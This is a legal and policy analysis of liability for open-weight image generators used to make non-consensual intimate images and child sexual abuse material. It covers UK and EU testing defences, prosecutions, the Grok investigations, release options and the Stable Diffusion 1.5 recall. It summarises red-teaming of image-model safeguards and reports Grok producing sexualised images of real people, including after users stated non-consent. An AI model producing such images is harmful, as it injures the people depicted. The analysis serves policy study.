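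Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations creating defences for people the Secretary of State has authorised. The section itself provides no defence. An authorised person may investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to produce prohibited material, or test whether it can produce such material. The regulations can impose conditions and fees, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and make it an offence to break the conditions. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it does not protect developers who test without authorisation.

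The defence can cover possessing a model as well as making images with it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives the example of an organisation that holds a CSAM generator to learn what it can do. Without an authorisation, the organisation could still argue under section 46B that it was preventing crime, but it would have to prove this after being charged.

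Section 112 lists the offences to which the new defence can apply. They include creating an intimate image under section 66E and making a CSAM generator under section 46A, but not making an intimate image generator under section 66I. This omission matters because testing whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning requires fine-tuning the model, which may count as adapting it for use as a generator. Regulations can protect someone testing CSAM safeguards, but someone testing safeguards for adult images would have to prove under section 66I that they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use, or rely on the separate defence for preventing crime.

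The omission may be unintended, because the government announced the testing defence in November 2025 and did not propose section 66I until February 2026. Ministers can amend the list by regulations, and they should, because the most informative tests of an open-weight model are attempts to remove its safeguards.

AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations. It is working with the Home Office on rules to prevent leaks, limit the testing and protect the researchers' wellbeing. These precautions are reasonable, but a small developer may not be able to meet them or pay the fees, and would then need an authorised organisation to test its model.

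Authorised testing could gradually change what the law expects of developers. A court should not criticise a developer for omitting a test that would have been a crime. But once an authorised tester offers the test at a reasonable price, releasing a capable image model without it will look more like neglect. AISI warns that checking base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, so a good result would not excuse a developer who later ignored reports of abuse.

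### The European red-teaming recital

In the EU scheme, Recital 13 treats red-teaming as an example of the ban's "without right" exception for CSAM when it is done to check whether a system complies. The scheme has no central list of approved testers and no licence to apply for.

This is simpler than the British scheme but gives testers less certainty. The exemption applies only to the AI Act, and a recital cannot create a defence that a member state's criminal law does not contain. A developer in a country without a suitable defence may therefore have to show that its safeguards work, yet risk prosecution for testing them in the most direct way. Such a developer would be wise to ask the national prosecutor or regulator first, and to use substitutes if the answer is unclear.

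A can avoid most of this difficulty for intimate images of adults by testing the model on several adults who have agreed in writing. It can measure how often the model produces nude images of them with the filter on, with the filter off and with an adapter loaded, and store the images securely. In England, A would need to document its precautions for any test that involved adapting the model. A's records would then include the success rate that matters most in D's case.

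## Who has been prosecuted, sued or fined so far?

A's test records would matter only if someone brought a case against A. Public sources up to early December 2026 report no case in which a court convicted a developer, or held one liable, merely for releasing weights that others used to make NCII or CSAM. Prosecutors have mostly charged people who made, shared or kept such images. Regulators and civil claimants have pursued nudification services and one large hosted system, Grok.

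### Users

William Yeates, an Adelaide law student, was the first person prosecuted under Australia's 2024 federal law on adult deepfakes, according to Mamamia's *I was not yours to expose* (2026). When he was 18, he turned a teenager's graduation photograph into pornography and spread it through several accounts on X. He pleaded guilty to two counts of creating or altering sexual material without consent and two of using a communications service to harass or offend. The judge found no malicious motive, according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Man Who Used AI to Turn Teen Girl's Graduation Photo Into Pornography* (2026) reports a sentence of two years and three months, with a release order that spared him immediate prison.

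The charge mentions creating, but the federal offence depends on transmission. Those two counts would have failed if Yeates had kept the picture to himself, as D did.

Antonio Rotondo (also known as Anthony) made fake nudes of women and girls while living in the Philippines. He emailed a Brisbane school images of its current and former pupils, and posted others on his own websites. Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026) describes the legal action that followed. Police arrested him in October 2023, when he travelled to Australia. A court fined him A$25,000 for contempt after he ignored an order to stop publishing, and in late 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay A$343,500 in a civil case brought by the regulator eSafety. A jury then convicted him of eleven counts of stalking, five of distributing intimate images and one of distributing child exploitation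 material. In September 2026 he received a two-year prison sentence, which he had already served while awaiting trial.

Rotondo told police that making the pictures was like having "X-ray vision glasses", but none of the 17 criminal counts against him was for making them. Prosecutors did not need one because he had also sent the pictures to the school.

*First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years in the United States. His crimes involved both real and AI-generated images, as well as threats of violence against many victims, so his sentence is a poor guide to the penalty for sharing a deepfake alone.

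Two other American cases rely on possession. KSL's *Southern Utah man given 5 years for using AI* describes a man found with CSAM he had made from photographs of children. In September 2026 federal prosecutors accused a 23-year-old of using an app to alter hundreds of photographs, some of minors, and of possessing the results, according to Tech Times UK's *Washington Man Allegedly Used AI to Turn Hundreds of Children's Public Photos* (2026). Both cases involve photographs of real children, unlike the possession charge against Steven Anderegg that the courts dismissed.

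South Korea has far more cases. Its National Police Agency reported catching 682 suspects for sexual deepfake crimes in 2024, of whom 548, or about 80 per cent, were teenagers. About a hundred were under 14 and too young for criminal punishment. The total does not separate making from sharing, and for most of that year making sexual deepfakes privately was not yet a crime. The figures still support the worry that these laws fall heavily on adolescents.

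No charge or conviction under section 66E, 66F or 66I of the English statute has been publicly reported. Some may have gone unreported, because journalists attend few hearings in the magistrates' courts, which try the making and requesting offences. Prosecutors still have time to bring cases over images made in 2026.

### People who sold images

Hugh Nelson, from Bolton in England, made CSAM to order from ordinary photographs of children, using 3D modelling software with an AI function. Some customers supplied pictures of children they knew. In October 2024 Bolton Crown Court sentenced him to 18 years. As with Strahler, the sentence reflects much more than the images, because his offences included encouraging the rape of a child as well as making and distributing indecent images.

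Europol's Operation Cumberland began with a Danish producer who sold AI-generated material by subscription and was arrested by Danish police in November 2024. His customers had paid a token sum for a password, which gave investigators a list that led them to 273 suspects. In February 2025, a joint operation by police from 19 countries led to 25 arrests. Investigators have no customer list to work from when people generate the same pictures on their own computers.

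Both men sold pictures. Public reports show no conviction for selling only an adapter or a fine-tuned model, which section 46A is meant to punish in England once it is in force.

### Nudification services

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites, which had together received more than 200 million visits in six months. The suit used California's unfair competition law, which lets a city treat a breach of other laws as an unlawful business practice. By June 2025 one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business, and ten of the sites had closed or become unavailable in California.

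Meta brought a narrower case in June 2025, when it sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind the CrushAI apps, in Hong Kong to stop it advertising them on Facebook and Instagram. Meta relied on its own advertising rules, so the apps would still be lawful to sell elsewhere even if it won completely.

Ofcom fined another operator, Itai Tech, £50,000 in November 2025 because its nudification site lacked proper age checks. Parliament had not yet made it an offence to supply the tool, and the rule that Ofcom could enforce was meant to keep children from seeing pornography and did not protect women from being depicted in it. Only the Chinese courts, in the Alien Chat and Yuyao cases, are known to have imprisoned operators for what their services generated.

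### What Grok produced

Grok is a chatbot built by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, and is available on Musk's social network X. In December 2025 it offered image generation and editing to all users, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users could give it a photograph of a real person and ask in a few words for that person to appear undressed or in a sexual pose. Grok's X account often posted the result publicly.

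*How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas) puts the output in early January 2026 at about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of them involving children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated a total of about three million, including 23,000 images of children, or less than 1 per cent. DutchNews also cites the three million figure in *Dutch ban Elon Musk’s Grok undressing app over abusive images* (2026). These figures are not counts of crimes, because a sexualised picture, such as one of a woman in a bikini, may not be an intimate image in law.

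### Who was responsible, according to the company

In early January X warned that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The company's lawyers took the same position at a Dutch hearing in March, saying that nobody could guarantee to prevent abuse and that xAI should not be punished for what malicious users did, as Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI’s Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images* reports. In November the company again blamed "bad actors" and said it had promptly tightened its protections.

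In January, the company limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

X was right that its users could be committing crimes, but more than one party can be responsible for the same picture. The more telling point is Virginia's allegation that the company itself marketed a "spicy mode", removed industry-standard safeguards and instructed the model to "assume good intent". If Virginia proves this, it will be hard to argue that the pictures came from outsiders misusing a carefully guarded product. However, Virginia's complaint relies heavily on press reports, and no court has tested it.

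### The investigations and their results

Ofcom opened its case against X on 12 January 2026. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone service, because the *Online Safety Act 2023* mainly regulates content that users share with each other or find through a search. Three days later it became a crime for a person in England to make such an image, but Ofcom gained no power over the tool that produced it. Wiggin notes that ministers also announced that the new offence would become a "priority offence", which obliges regulated services to act against such images before anybody complains.

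By 14 October X had fixed a fault that let unverified accounts reach some pornography, and Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records no findings on those duties. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February Britain's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation that covers how xAI both developed and ran Grok. Regulators may therefore be able to act against a developer under data protection law when they cannot under the Online Safety Act.

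On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced an inquiry under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The inquiry was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) examined X's three annual risk reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. None had assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle considers Grok part of X's service or a system related to it. She asks whether Europe needed a new ban on nudification more than it needed to enforce this law. The question is fair, but the Act regulates platforms and would do little about a nudify website with few users.

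The firmest result came in a private lawsuit by Offlimits, a Dutch centre for victims of online abuse, which won a preliminary injunction against xAI and X in Amsterdam on 26 March. xAI's lawyers said that strict safeguards had been in place since 20 January, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*. Offlimits responded with a video of a nude person that it had made with Grok shortly before the hearing, and the judge found reasonable doubt that the safeguards worked.

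According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order forbids generating undressed images of Dutch residents without their explicit consent, and bars X from offering the function while people can still use it to make illegal images. The penalty is €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026), which won the case, says the order has worldwide effect in practice because Grok does not check where the people in the photographs live. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) describes the case as one of the first times a judge had considered xAI's responsibility for its tools. However, the order is a preliminary injunction, so it is provisional and does not make xAI liable for pictures already made.

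California's attorney general opened an investigation in mid-January and within days demanded that xAI stop producing the material. On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies misled the public about their safeguards and is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and the profits. By early December neither suit had reached judgment, and neither Ofcom nor the Commission had fined X over Grok's images.

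### Why Grok is a poor guide to downloadable weights

The image model behind Grok, which Ding and colleagues list among closed models, stayed under the control of Musk's companies. They ran it, wrote its instructions, owned the network that displayed its output, and could put it behind a paywall overnight. A daily penalty makes sense against such a defendant because the defendant can comply. A could obey an order to withdraw its file, but no penalty would remove the copy on D's computer.

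The legal grounds do not transfer well either. Ofcom and the Commission are enforcing duties that apply to social networks, and A doesn't run one. Outsiders could estimate Grok's output because so much of it was public, but nobody can count pictures like D's.

Two parts of the episode could still matter to a publisher of weights. The Amsterdam judge attached considerable importance to a fresh test showing that the safeguards had failed, and anyone can run such a test on a model they have downloaded. Virginia's argument does not depend on hosting. If A promised in its published description that its model could not produce intimate images of real people, and knew otherwise, a state could accuse A of deceiving the public without showing that A helped D.

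### Hosts and base developers

Model hosts have faced pressure but few formal proceedings. Hugging Face changed its terms after eSafety raised concerns, and eSafety announced no penalty. There are no recorded cases against base model developers over creation offences. American prosecutors charged Anderegg but not the company that released Stable Diffusion, and Getty's suit against that company concerned copyright.

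The search behind that finding relied on public reports and official pages, mostly in English, so it would miss sealed charges, private settlements, warning letters and unannounced investigations. The absence of cases also does not establish that releasing weights is lawful, since no court is known to have considered such a charge and rejected it.

| Actor | Case | Legal basis | Act relied on | Outcome |
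|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | Yeates, South Australia, October 2026 | Federal deepfake and harassment offences | Sharing, aggravated by making | Two years and three months, released on an order |
| | Rotondo, Federal Court of Australia, late 2025 | Online safety law (civil) | Sharing | A$343,500 penalty |
| | Rotondo, Queensland, September 2026 | Stalking and distribution offences | Sharing | Two years |
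| | Strahler, United States, September 2026 | Take It Down Act and other crimes | Sharing and threats | 15 years |
| | Utah man, 2026 | CSAM law | Possessing | Five years |
| | Washington man, September 2026 | Federal CSAM law | Possessing | Charged |
| **Sellers of images** | Nelson, Bolton Crown Court, October 2024 | CSAM offences and encouraging rape | Making and sharing | 18 years |
| | Operation Cumberland, 19 countries, February 2025 | National CSAM laws | Selling and obtaining | 25 arrests |
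| **Nudification and sexual chat services** | San Francisco, from August 2024 | Unfair competition law | Supplying | One $100,000 settlement, ten sites closed or unavailable in California |
| | Meta, Hong Kong, June 2025 | Meta's advertising rules | Advertising | Filed, no reported judgment |
| | Itai Tech, Ofcom, November 2025 | Age-check duty | Giving access without checks | £50,000 fine |
| | Alien Chat and Yuyao, China | Obscenity law | Making | 18 months to four years |
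| **Large hosted system (Grok)** | Ofcom, January 2026 | *Online Safety Act 2023* | Letting users share | Open |
| | European Commission, January 2026 | Digital Services Act | Failing to manage risk | Open |
| | Amsterdam court, March 2026 | Civil claim by Offlimits | Making and sharing | Injunction |
| | Virginia and Oregon, November 2026 | Consumer protection law | Supplying, and misdescribing safeguards | Pending |
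| **Model host** | Hugging Face, eSafety, November 2025 | Australian industry standard | Distributing models | New terms, no penalty announced |
| **Base developer** | None found | | | |

### Why the record looks like this

Most of these defendants gave themselves away. Yeates posted on X, Rotondo wrote to a school, and the nudification sites advertised for customers. Investigators usually find someone like D only by searching a device, which helps to explain why possession features in the American cases. The search also gives a prosecutor nearly all the proof needed against the device's owner, but much less against B or A, because a picture seldom reveals which model produced it, and even identifying the model correctly would not show what its publisher intended.

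Borders protect sellers and operators more than they protect ordinary users. Australian police could arrest Rotondo only because he flew to the Gold Coast, and Meta had to sue in Hong Kong. Many nudification companies have no office or bank account that a British or American court could reach.

The laws aimed at tools are also very new. In early December, section 66I was five months old, the EU ban had applied for a few days, and an appeals court had put Minnesota's law on hold. Yeates, who pleaded guilty, was sentenced 20 months after his last offence in February 2025. At that pace, someone who supplied an illegal generator in July 2026 would be sentenced around March 2028.

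Ding and colleagues also point out that several American states punish creating an intimate deepfake without defining who in the supply chain counts as its creator. Given that uncertainty, a prosecutor will naturally charge the person who typed the prompt.

Visibility and borders are a weaker explanation for the lack of cases against base developers. The best-known ones are registered companies that publish models under their own names, so a prosecutor could find them far more easily than an anonymous adapter maker. The more likely reason is that hardly any statute covered supplying a model until 2026, and most of the newer statutes require a prohibited purpose, which a developer of general-purpose models can plausibly deny.

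## How could developers and lawmakers respond, and at what cost?

No court is known to have held a base developer liable, but A still has to decide how to release its next model. Suppose the new model is better than the one D used and can edit photographs in addition to generating pictures from text. A could publish it on the old terms, publish a less capable model, or keep the weights private.

### Five ways to release a model

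| Option | Legal risk it lowers | Legal risk it leaves | What lawful users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release on the old terms**, with a removable filter and a licence | Charges that depend on A intending misuse | The EU ban, if the release counts as a system; aiding in Germany, if the moderation is out of date | Nothing |
| **Filter the training data more thoroughly**, then release | The EU ban and German aiding | Whatever the model can still do, especially after fine-tuning | Some accuracy in depicting bodies or children |
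| **Release behind an identity check or a stricter licence** | German youth-protection law; businesses such as E have to answer to A for breaches | Nearly everything else, since one user can repost the file | Anonymity, and often commercial use |
| **Withhold photo editing or nudity** | The EU ban and Minnesota's law | Adapters and tools that other people add | Photo restoration, or life drawing and medical illustration |
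| **Offer only a hosted service** | Helping people who run copies out of A's sight | Responsibility for what A's own computers produce | Privacy, control and the chance to study the weights |

A developer can combine these options, as Black Forest Labs does with its FLUX models. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) explains that the company filters nudity and known CSAM out of its training data, then fine-tunes each model several times to suppress what remains. Before releasing five open-weight FLUX.2 models, it hired the testing firm Cinder to attack them with nearly 4,000 prompts. The extra training cut the number of vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 per cent, and the finished models had less than a tenth as many as other popular open-weight models.

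The results are impressive, but the company commissioned the tests of its own products and published comparisons instead of the share of attempts that succeeded. The tests also could not directly measure what happens after fine-tuning or with an adapter loaded. The company expects its safeguards to make such changes harder, which is plausible, but a court considering an adapter like B's would want a measurement.

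Black Forest Labs lets anyone use the two smallest FLUX.2 models commercially but releases the larger ones under a non-commercial licence. The European Open Source AI Index lists the largest, FLUX.2 [dev], as "gated", meaning users must meet a condition, such as accepting terms, before downloading it. The company also sends takedown requests to businesses that misuse its models. A could send one to E's website but would never find out about D.

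Checking identities could even increase A's risk. If an applicant's messages reveal what he wants the model for and A approves him anyway, A has knowingly helped a particular customer, which is much worse than foreseeing misuse in general. Therefore, A should not collect information that nobody will read. Age checks have a clearer benefit in Germany, where Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that a provider might be liable for making pornographic or extremely violent material available to minors.

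Withholding photo editing would remove the easiest way to turn a stranger's photograph into a nude, but it would also disappoint people who want to repair old family pictures. Black Forest Labs compromised on its editing model, FLUX.1 Kontext. According to NVIDIA's page on the model, the developer offered one version only through its own service and released the weights of another after outside testers had tried to produce CSAM and NCII with it.

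### The argument for hosting, and its price

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' advice to prefer hosting is sound if a developer only wants to avoid being an accessory to what strangers do with a file. But hosting also gives the operator knowledge of misuse, which creates duties to act. Grok's owners had full control over their model and now face several regulators and two American states.

This control reduces users' privacy. A patient who wants to illustrate her own surgery, or an abuse survivor who makes art about what happened to her, would have to send those pictures to a company. The company may not want them either, because storing images can create additional legal duties.

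Withholding weights would limit the experiments researchers can run. Creţu and colleagues could show how easily fine-tuning undoes filtering because they controlled the weights of the models they tested. A hosted model can also change or disappear between experiments. A developer could give selected researchers private access to the weights, but it would then be choosing who scrutinises its models.

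Competition would also suffer if hosting became the only safe option, because a few companies would decide what everyone else may generate and at what price. Black Forest Labs, which calls itself a small team, says that open weights let anyone build on its work, from "kitchen table startups" to large enterprises. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but that doesn't make it less true.

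These costs weigh more heavily against hosting a well-filtered general model than against hosting one built to produce nudity, where checking consent matters most.

### Punish only tools made for abuse

Lawmakers could confine liability to tools with a prohibited purpose, as Tennessee does for CSAM. Such a law would pose little legal risk to A but would put the makers of a nudify app at risk. EDRi and its partners, who speak for civil-liberties groups, want any ban to target only non-consensual abuse and CSAM. They also argue that stronger data protection and transparency laws would help victims, and that the EU was weakening both while celebrating the ban.

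A narrow law still has to be enforced. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that most of the biggest nudification sites were still online when the ban began, and that nobody could verify their safeguards. A ban aimed at apps can also miss the underlying models, since the tools that undress people do not have to be apps, as The Next Web points out in its coverage of AI Forensics' tests of Hugging Face.

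### Impose a duty of care on general models

Child-protection bodies want to go further. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found more than 3,400 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Its *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) calls for a British AI Bill with compulsory testing before release, to ensure that systems "cannot be adapted to generate CSAM". In an article for the EU, the IWF asks lawmakers to criminalise tools designed for CSAM and to treat the creation of CSAM as a systemic risk under the AI Act.

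A requirement that models "cannot be adapted" would, taken literally, rule out nearly every capable open-weight image model, since fine-tuning can restore what filtering removed. The IWF also asks for built-in protections that make abuse "technically more difficult", which developers can provide. A bill would have to choose between the first standard, which is close to a ban on open weights, and the second, which is a duty to take precautions.

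IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an article by two AI safety experts, proposes requiring companies to remove any model "capable of producing CSAM" from their platforms. This could include even models whose developers took every available precaution.

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation that also signed EDRi's paper, takes a position in between. In its policy brief *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the EU ban but wanted it to cover only systems without adequate safeguards. They argued that anyone who builds an application on a model and removes its protections should be liable instead of the model's provider. Their version of the ban would exempt systems whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass, so it might still cover A's removable filter.

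The brief also calls for apps and general-purpose AI that edit pictures of real people to obtain those people's consent, except for art and satire. A developer could build a consent check into a hosted service, but a home user could delete it from a downloaded program. The consent requirement is therefore hard to reconcile with the brief's aim of protecting open-source developers.

Victims' organisations have mostly pressured services and websites. Offlimits, the Dutch victims' centre, went to court against Grok. Ding and colleagues describe campaigns against sites that distribute the images, and cite advocates, including the American anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN, who warn that "spicy" chatbot modes will predictably lead to more abuse. These groups want measures that work quickly, and a prosecution over a model's training data would be too slow.

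### Promise protection for defined precautions

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a developer who takes specified steps will not be liable for what others do. Several groups described here make related proposals, but none sets out a safe harbour in detail. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues worry that German law may unintentionally criminalise researchers who share weights, and ask lawmakers to state what providers must do and which low-risk uses need less moderation. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann suggest considering extra protection for open-source providers who take reasonable precautions.

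A useful version would require clean training data, outside tests with the filter off and after some fine-tuning, published results, and an address for complaints. It would also have to say what counts as passing. If a model produces a prohibited image with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p ≈ 3/n.

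A model that never failed in 3,800 attempts could still have a failure rate of about 0.08 per cent. At that rate, a million prohibited requests would produce nearly 800 images, even if users were no more inventive than the testers. A statute should specify the number of tests and the maximum failure rate, because a requirement that a model be "tested" means very little without them.

One objection is that developers would do only what the list requires. Lawmakers could let the protection expire for new downloads after, say, a year, while keeping it for earlier ones. This would fit the German rule about the moment of download, and researchers would know when an archived model needs attention. A developer who ignored specific reports of misuse should lose the protection sooner.

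### Put duties on hosts and payment firms

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts require evidence of consent before accepting a model of a real person. This would have stopped B's adapter without anyone guessing B's purpose. They also cite Civitai's report that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and was removing another five to ten models a month. The figures are self-reported and exclude any models Civitai missed, but they suggest that screening uploads does some good.

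Brandstätter (2026) reports in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the European Commission was examining AI Forensics' findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

Lawful users lose out when an overcautious host or payment company removes their work by mistake. Ding and colleagues add that when one model or app disappears, another quickly takes its place, and they call for research into how action against one technology affects the others. Payment rules would not affect D, because D paid nobody.

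### Will liability stop lawful releases?

Critics of broad liability predict that it will deter developers from releasing open-weight models. Such an effect would be hard to observe because companies rarely announce models they have decided not to publish. There is no well-documented example yet of a developer withholding a general image model because of a creation or tool offence.

In the best-documented change in practice, public pressure seems to have made a developer more careful without stopping its releases. Black Forest Labs joined the Internet Watch Foundation in March 2025 to get access to its detection tools (IWF 2025), then tested its five FLUX.2 models more than it needed to before releasing them. But this is one company, and it released those models before section 66I or the EU ban applied.

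There is better evidence of a chilling effect on hosts, since Civitai cited regulation when it banned all models of real people, including lawful ones.

An unclear law may do more harm than a strict one. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, written for the Swedish digital-rights group Femte juli, Alexandersson (2026) is among those who find it unclear whether the EU ban covers distributing weights alone. A large company can pay for advice on that question, but a doctoral student may decide not to upload the model.

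Deterring careful developers could also make things worse. Black Forest Labs says it is the only American or European laboratory releasing frontier open-weight image models, and that its rivals' models, including those of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, did much worse in its tests. If it withdrew, some users would switch to models with weaker safeguards. The company benefits from this argument, so legislators should ask for independent tests before relying on it.

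### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the problem of recall

The opposite complaint is that liability comes too late, because nobody can recall the models people already have. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the best test of this claim.

Runway released the model in 2022, and Stability AI paid for the computing power to train it. The training data came from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned pictures. In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported that a search of the collection using image fingerprints and classifiers had found many hundreds of instances of CSAM. These made up less than one picture in a million, so they probably explain little of what the model could do. The discovery still mattered because each picture showed the abuse of a real child.

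According to Fortune (2023), Thiel wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering versions of the model, particularly those without safeguards that people often used for abuse. He did not expect to erase the model, but he wanted it to be available only in the most obscure parts of the internet.

Eight months later it was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with over six million downloads in a month. For the IEEE Spectrum article, Hugging Face and Civitai were asked why they still hosted it. At the end of August 2024, Runway removed it from Hugging Face, which said it had not taken the model down itself. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway as calling this a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained. The timing suggests that the questions had some effect, but Runway did not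 say so or mention legal liability.

Runway's withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did little to limit access to it. Civitai kept the model and hundreds of derivatives, telling IEEE Spectrum that it did not know what the training data was and would act only on evidence of misuse. Other users put copies back on Hugging Face. The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* there describes one copy as a mirror of Runway's deleted page, and *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* contains a file identical to the original, kept partly for testing old models. In early 2025, Hawkins and colleagues found that the model was still being downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face.

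The fall from six million downloads to three million is not a reliable measure of the withdrawal's effect, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly and newer models were competing for users. But the remaining downloads do show that a mainstream site was still distributing new copies, which is a simpler reason for the withdrawal's failure than the copies already on people's laptops. Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies by their hashes, though not the converted version in the same archive, which has a different hash. A duty on hosts could therefore have achieved more than Runway's decision did, even if every copy on a home computer remained.

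Old models also matter less as better ones appear. Black Forest Labs released the first FLUX models in the same month that Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, and uploads of celebrity adapters to Civitai jumped. Hawkins and colleagues found that by December 2024, 44 per cent of the new FLUX adapters there depicted identifiable people. Users who moved to FLUX adopted a model that its developer could have tested and changed before release, when the law can still make a difference.

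The older models can still do harm, however. In the same study, Stable Diffusion adapters of real people had about as many downloads on Civitai as the FLUX ones, though the Stable Diffusion adapters had been available for longer. A law passed now cannot remove the abilities those models already have, and D could keep using A's first model whatever A decides about the second.
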